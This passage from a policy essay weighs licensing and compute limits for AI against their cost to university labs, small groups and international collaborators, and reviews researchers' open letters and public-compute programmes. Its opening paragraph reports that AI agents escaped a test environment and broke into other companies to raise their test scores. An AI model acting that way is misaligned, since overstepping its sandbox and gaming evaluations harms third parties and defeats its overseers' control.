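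Events have also weakened the claim about development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a closed testing environment and broken into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a test. Testing is a kind of use, so the incident doesn't strictly contradict Howard's argument. But a rule about products and customers would not have covered it, because no customer was involved.

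Howard was too confident in calling limits on training compute impossible to enforce. He argued that volunteers could pool their gaming computers over the internet, but by late 2025 nobody had trained a model near the size of a leading one that way. He may still be right about less capable models, which volunteer networks are already big enough to train.

Chen and colleagues offer indirect evidence of how much would be lost if small groups did less research. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 that reported their chips, the fifth with the most computing power accounted for 84% to 90% of total computing power each year but only 27% to 32% of citations. Groups with few chips therefore produce much of the work that other researchers use. Citations are a poor measure of whether a paper makes AI safer or exposes a company's mistake, but these figures suggest that a limit low enough to burden ordinary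 laboratories would do real harm to science.

### What a small group pays for permission

The AI Alliance, whose members include companies and universities that favour open development, said SB 1047 put "undue burdens" on open-source work and would limit start-ups' access to advanced models. Compliance costs do tend to be fixed, while budgets vary enormously. A thorough customer check might cost $4,500, which is 5% of the rental value of the month of computing used by the laboratory with 64 H100s, but only about 0.001% for a developer renting a tenth of New Carlisle for 90 days.

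Delay would be worse, because the median project in the survey by Hao and colleagues lasted 123 days and a 90-day review would last nearly three quarters as long. A company can rent out its chips while it waits, an option that a doctoral student with a conference deadline doesn't have.

Universities also differ in how well they can handle paperwork. Allen and Taufer, of the universities of Wyoming and Tennessee, describe academics who already act as budget planners and compliance officers because their institutions lack the staff. They write that the scarce resource "is not only money; it is time". In states that get special federal help because they win few research grants, the median research university spends $6.1 million a year on computing research, compared with $14.9 million elsewhere. If getting an exemption required a lawyer, it would mostly help better-staffed universities, which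 need it least.

Supporters can correctly reply that a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations spares all these people from rules on training runs. It doesn't protect them from a limit on clusters, which authorities may come to prefer for several reasons given in earlier sections.

### Foreign students and collaborators

Rules that select customers by nationality could also affect international research, though their direct effect on students would be limited. A Chinese student using Stanford's cluster isn't a restricted company under the November 2026 rule, and the chips are in the United States anyway. The draft rule of January 2024 would have required cloud providers to identify a foreign student who opened an account in her own name, but not one who used her American university's account.

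Joint projects are more exposed. If a professor in Singapore works with a Chinese company that rents 64 H100s in Malaysia for their project, the order would use about 8% of the American limit. If the data centre has to add the order to what other restricted companies rent, as WilmerHale's reading of the rule suggests, it could still push the total over the limit. The operator might also refuse the order to avoid questions when it next buys chips. BIS could prevent some of this by publishing a compute threshold below which providers need not count academic projects, but small exceptions add up, and a developer could disguise its own work as several university collaborations.

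### Researchers who want limits

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the signatory list in *Pacing the Frontier* by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). A few days later, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* in the newsletter thezvi.

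The signatories argue that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control them. They say society may need the option to buy time, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone because its rivals would carry on. They ask the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

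As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes, the statement doesn't call for a stop or a pause. The text that thezvi reprinted doesn't mention chips, clusters or licences. The tools it asks for could include ways to monitor training, so supporters of compute rules can reasonably see it as an opening for their proposals. But it asks for the means to slow development, and people who disagree about when to use them could all sign it. The signatories work for companies that would probably get licences easily, which is a reason to treat their views on competition with some care, though not their views on what the models can do.

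When Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence, several other employees went further and backed it by name. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games", the Los Angeles Times reported. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe. The bill makes federal approval a condition for advanced AI, so both men come closer to supporting licences than the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" do. However, Scholz's statement was about the ban, and neither man's published remarks mention permits for clusters.

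Public appeals to restrict AI often specify what should stop but leave open whether an authority would control chips, training runs or releases. In March 2023, an open letter called on laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. A statement in October 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public supported it.

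Open-model developers were organising that same summer, with Nvidia leading a letter in support of models with published parameters. Willison quotes the letter's appeal to a "long tradition of learning from, building upon, and improving existing technologies". Anthropic didn't sign. It answered that it had never advocated banning such models, but warned that they could be misused in cyberattacks and biological attacks, and called for action against large-scale distillation.

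Some researchers favor preparing without committing to slow down. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues responded to "Pacing the Frontier" with measures they think would be worth having even if automated research proves less dangerous than feared. They rule out any new system that officials are likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. They say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides.

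No one appears to have published a survey of AI researchers on whether governments should license clusters or large training runs. The nearest is a 2023 survey of 51 experts, cited in *Coordinated Pausing*, in which 93% thought laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous abilities. The sample was small, and the question covered only what companies should do after a failed test. Open letters don't show what researchers in general think, because people choose whether to sign them. Organizers of a large conference could get a better answer by adding questions to the registration form, asking separately about a limit of 64 chips and a limit of 100,000.

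### Exemptions, quick approval and public compute

Exempting small jobs would work better than the simplest remedy, which is to exempt universities. A university exemption with no size limit would be a mistake, because a company could pay a professor to do its training run on the Texas cluster, which could pass the EU's threshold in about a month. If reporting started at 10^24 operations, as Seferis and Fist suggest for catching divided runs, the laboratory with 64 H100s could do 15 of its month-long runs before reaching that limit.

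Universities could apply such a rule with little extra work because their queueing software already records who asked for how many chips and for how long. The computing centre would register once and could then run any job below the limit without reporting it. It would add up jobs by project rather than by student, so that 20 students couldn't avoid the limit by each running part of a large job. For safety researchers who need 135 chips to hold a large model, the permit could limit the total number of operations instead of the number of chips.

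A licensing authority would still have to decide on larger academic jobs. Allen and Taufer describe how ACCESS, an NSF programme that allocates time on national computers, approves small first requests quickly and sends large ones to competitive review. The authority could do the same, and approve applications automatically if it hadn't objected within a week or two. Automatic approval is dangerous for the largest runs, but much less so for a university project at a tenth of the EU's threshold.

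Politicians' favorite remedy is public compute. SB 1047 only set up a group to plan a public cluster called CalCompute, and only if a later budget paid for the work. Supporters presented the cluster in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* as help for academic research and start-ups. Li has also asked Congress for more public compute. She and a colleague told congressional staff in 2024 that universities couldn't afford basic research on generative AI, according to TheWrap's *Universities Are Woefully Under-Resourced For AI Research. They’re Fighting To Change That*. The article compared Stanford's 300 chips with the 1.8 million that Microsoft expected to have.

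The national programme is small by that standard. The pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026, the NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. If the centre could spend all of that on renting H100s at $1.80 an hour, it would have about 2,200 of them for a year, or between two and three for each of the 900 teams and educators. Renting a tenth of New Carlisle for 90 days would cost about nine times as much as the whole award.

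That would still double or triple what some academics have, and a shared public machine would be easier to supervise than hundreds of private ones. But it wouldn't let outsiders train a leading model or check a company's claims about one. More than 500 researchers answered the survey in *Resource Democratization*, and they worried more about finding skilled people and data than about getting chips. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the heaviest users of compute worried about it most, and that some researchers doubted the government should provide it at all.

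Public machines have also mostly served institutions that were already strong. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. Current funding for ACCESS ends in 2027, and the new centre is still working out how the permanent resource will operate. If Congress passed a strict cluster limit before then, smaller universities would have to apply for permits for their own machines, with no public machine ready to replace them.
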